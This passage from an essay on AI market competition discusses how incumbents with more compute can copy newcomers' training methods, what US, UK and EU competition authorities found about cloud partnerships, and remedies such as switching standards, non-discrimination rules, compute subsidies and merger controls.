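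A much better idea would let a newcomer get more from a small amount of compute, but incumbents can copy the idea before the newcomer has time to grow. Suppose a newcomer has a tenth of a leader's compute and invents a method that needs only a fifth as much for the same result. It can then do as much as a developer with half the leader's compute. Once the leader adopts the method, the newcomer is back to a tenth. Raising money and building large data centres takes one to two years, while a good training method can spread in months.

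Reasoning models spread in this way. OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, DeepSeek released R1 four months later, and every leading developer soon used large-scale reinforcement learning. Goldstein and Salib think such rapid copying protects against monopoly. But copying also protects incumbents from newcomers, because the companies with the most compute can gain the most from a copied idea.

An entrant can slow the copying by keeping its method secret, as leading developers increasingly do. It could also use its early lead to get compute from suppliers, much as Anthropic persuaded cloud companies to build for it. So incumbents can't always shut out a newcomer with new ideas, but the newcomer probably needs either a series of such ideas or one that rivals can't work out from the finished product.

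### What competition authorities have found

Authorities began examining these questions well before the largest contracts, and Korinek and Vipra describe the early inquiries. In June 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned that a few companies might control the data, skilled staff and computing power that AI requires. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. The US Department of Justice examined Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software helps customers get more work out of their GPUs.

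Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) identified three risks in 2024:

- Companies that control chips, data or other inputs might restrict access to them.
- Companies that are already strong in consumer or business markets might use that position to distort competition between models.
- Partnerships might extend the power of companies that are already dominant.

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) reports that the European Commission's 2024 analysis raised similar concerns about inputs, partnerships, cloud services and distribution. In July 2024 the American, British and European authorities issued a joint statement about these concerns.

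In January 2025 FTC staff reported that the partnership contracts gave cloud companies shares of revenue and some rights of consultation and control, and required developers to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud. The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about them. In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but not control.

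Regulators then turned to the cloud market. In July 2025, a CMA inquiry recommended that the authority consider special rules for Amazon and Microsoft. In November 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether their cloud services should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, a law that imposes extra duties on the largest platforms.

### Which remedies address the barrier

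Many proposed remedies aim to make switching easier. Kshirsagar and Chen want common interfaces for models, rights to export data, and security certificates that customers can carry from one cloud to another. Korinek and Vipra suggest similar standards, and services that offer several models for one subscription. These measures would help a developer that already had a good model, but they wouldn't help a developer pay for building one.

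Rules on access to compute would address the main barrier more directly. Korinek and Vipra propose non-discrimination rules for access to models, like those that generally require electricity companies to charge similar customers the same price. Regulators could apply the same principle to cloud companies that rent chips to developers while competing with them. Such a rule would still let cloud companies charge less for long commitments, which newcomers with weak credit can't easily make.

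Governments could instead subsidise compute. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) reports that Beijing's city government has committed 100 million yuan a year to this, or about $14 million. That would rent roughly 800 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each. It could help firms adapt existing models, which is the use Qian and colleagues study, but OpenAI's compute budget is thousands of times larger. Even for adapting models, they find that subsidies benefit consumers only when compute and data preparation are already fairly cheap.

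Korinek and Vipra also discuss requiring leading developers to share research results and give outsiders quick access to their best tools. This would help followers catch up sooner and weaken the feedback loop in which better models speed up research. It would also reduce the reward for being first, and Korinek and Vipra note that wider access to powerful models can create safety risks.

Goldstein and Salib would not intervene for now. They draw on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who argue that innovation is greatest when firms face enough competition to make them improve but can still profit from doing so. A market with a few leaders and close followers might be near that point. Goldstein and Salib particularly oppose letting one regulated company serve the whole market, because nobody knows which line of research will succeed and several firms need to try different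 ones.

Waiting to intervene is reasonable while the leading developers compete hard and others remain close behind. It is riskier when a merger or an exclusive contract would be hard to undo. Korinek and Vipra want stronger powers to block harmful acquisitions in advance, because a buyer can absorb a start-up's secrets before a court reverses the deal. The 2024 deals involving Inflection, Adept and Character.AI show that a company can get much of the benefit of an acquisition without buying the firm.
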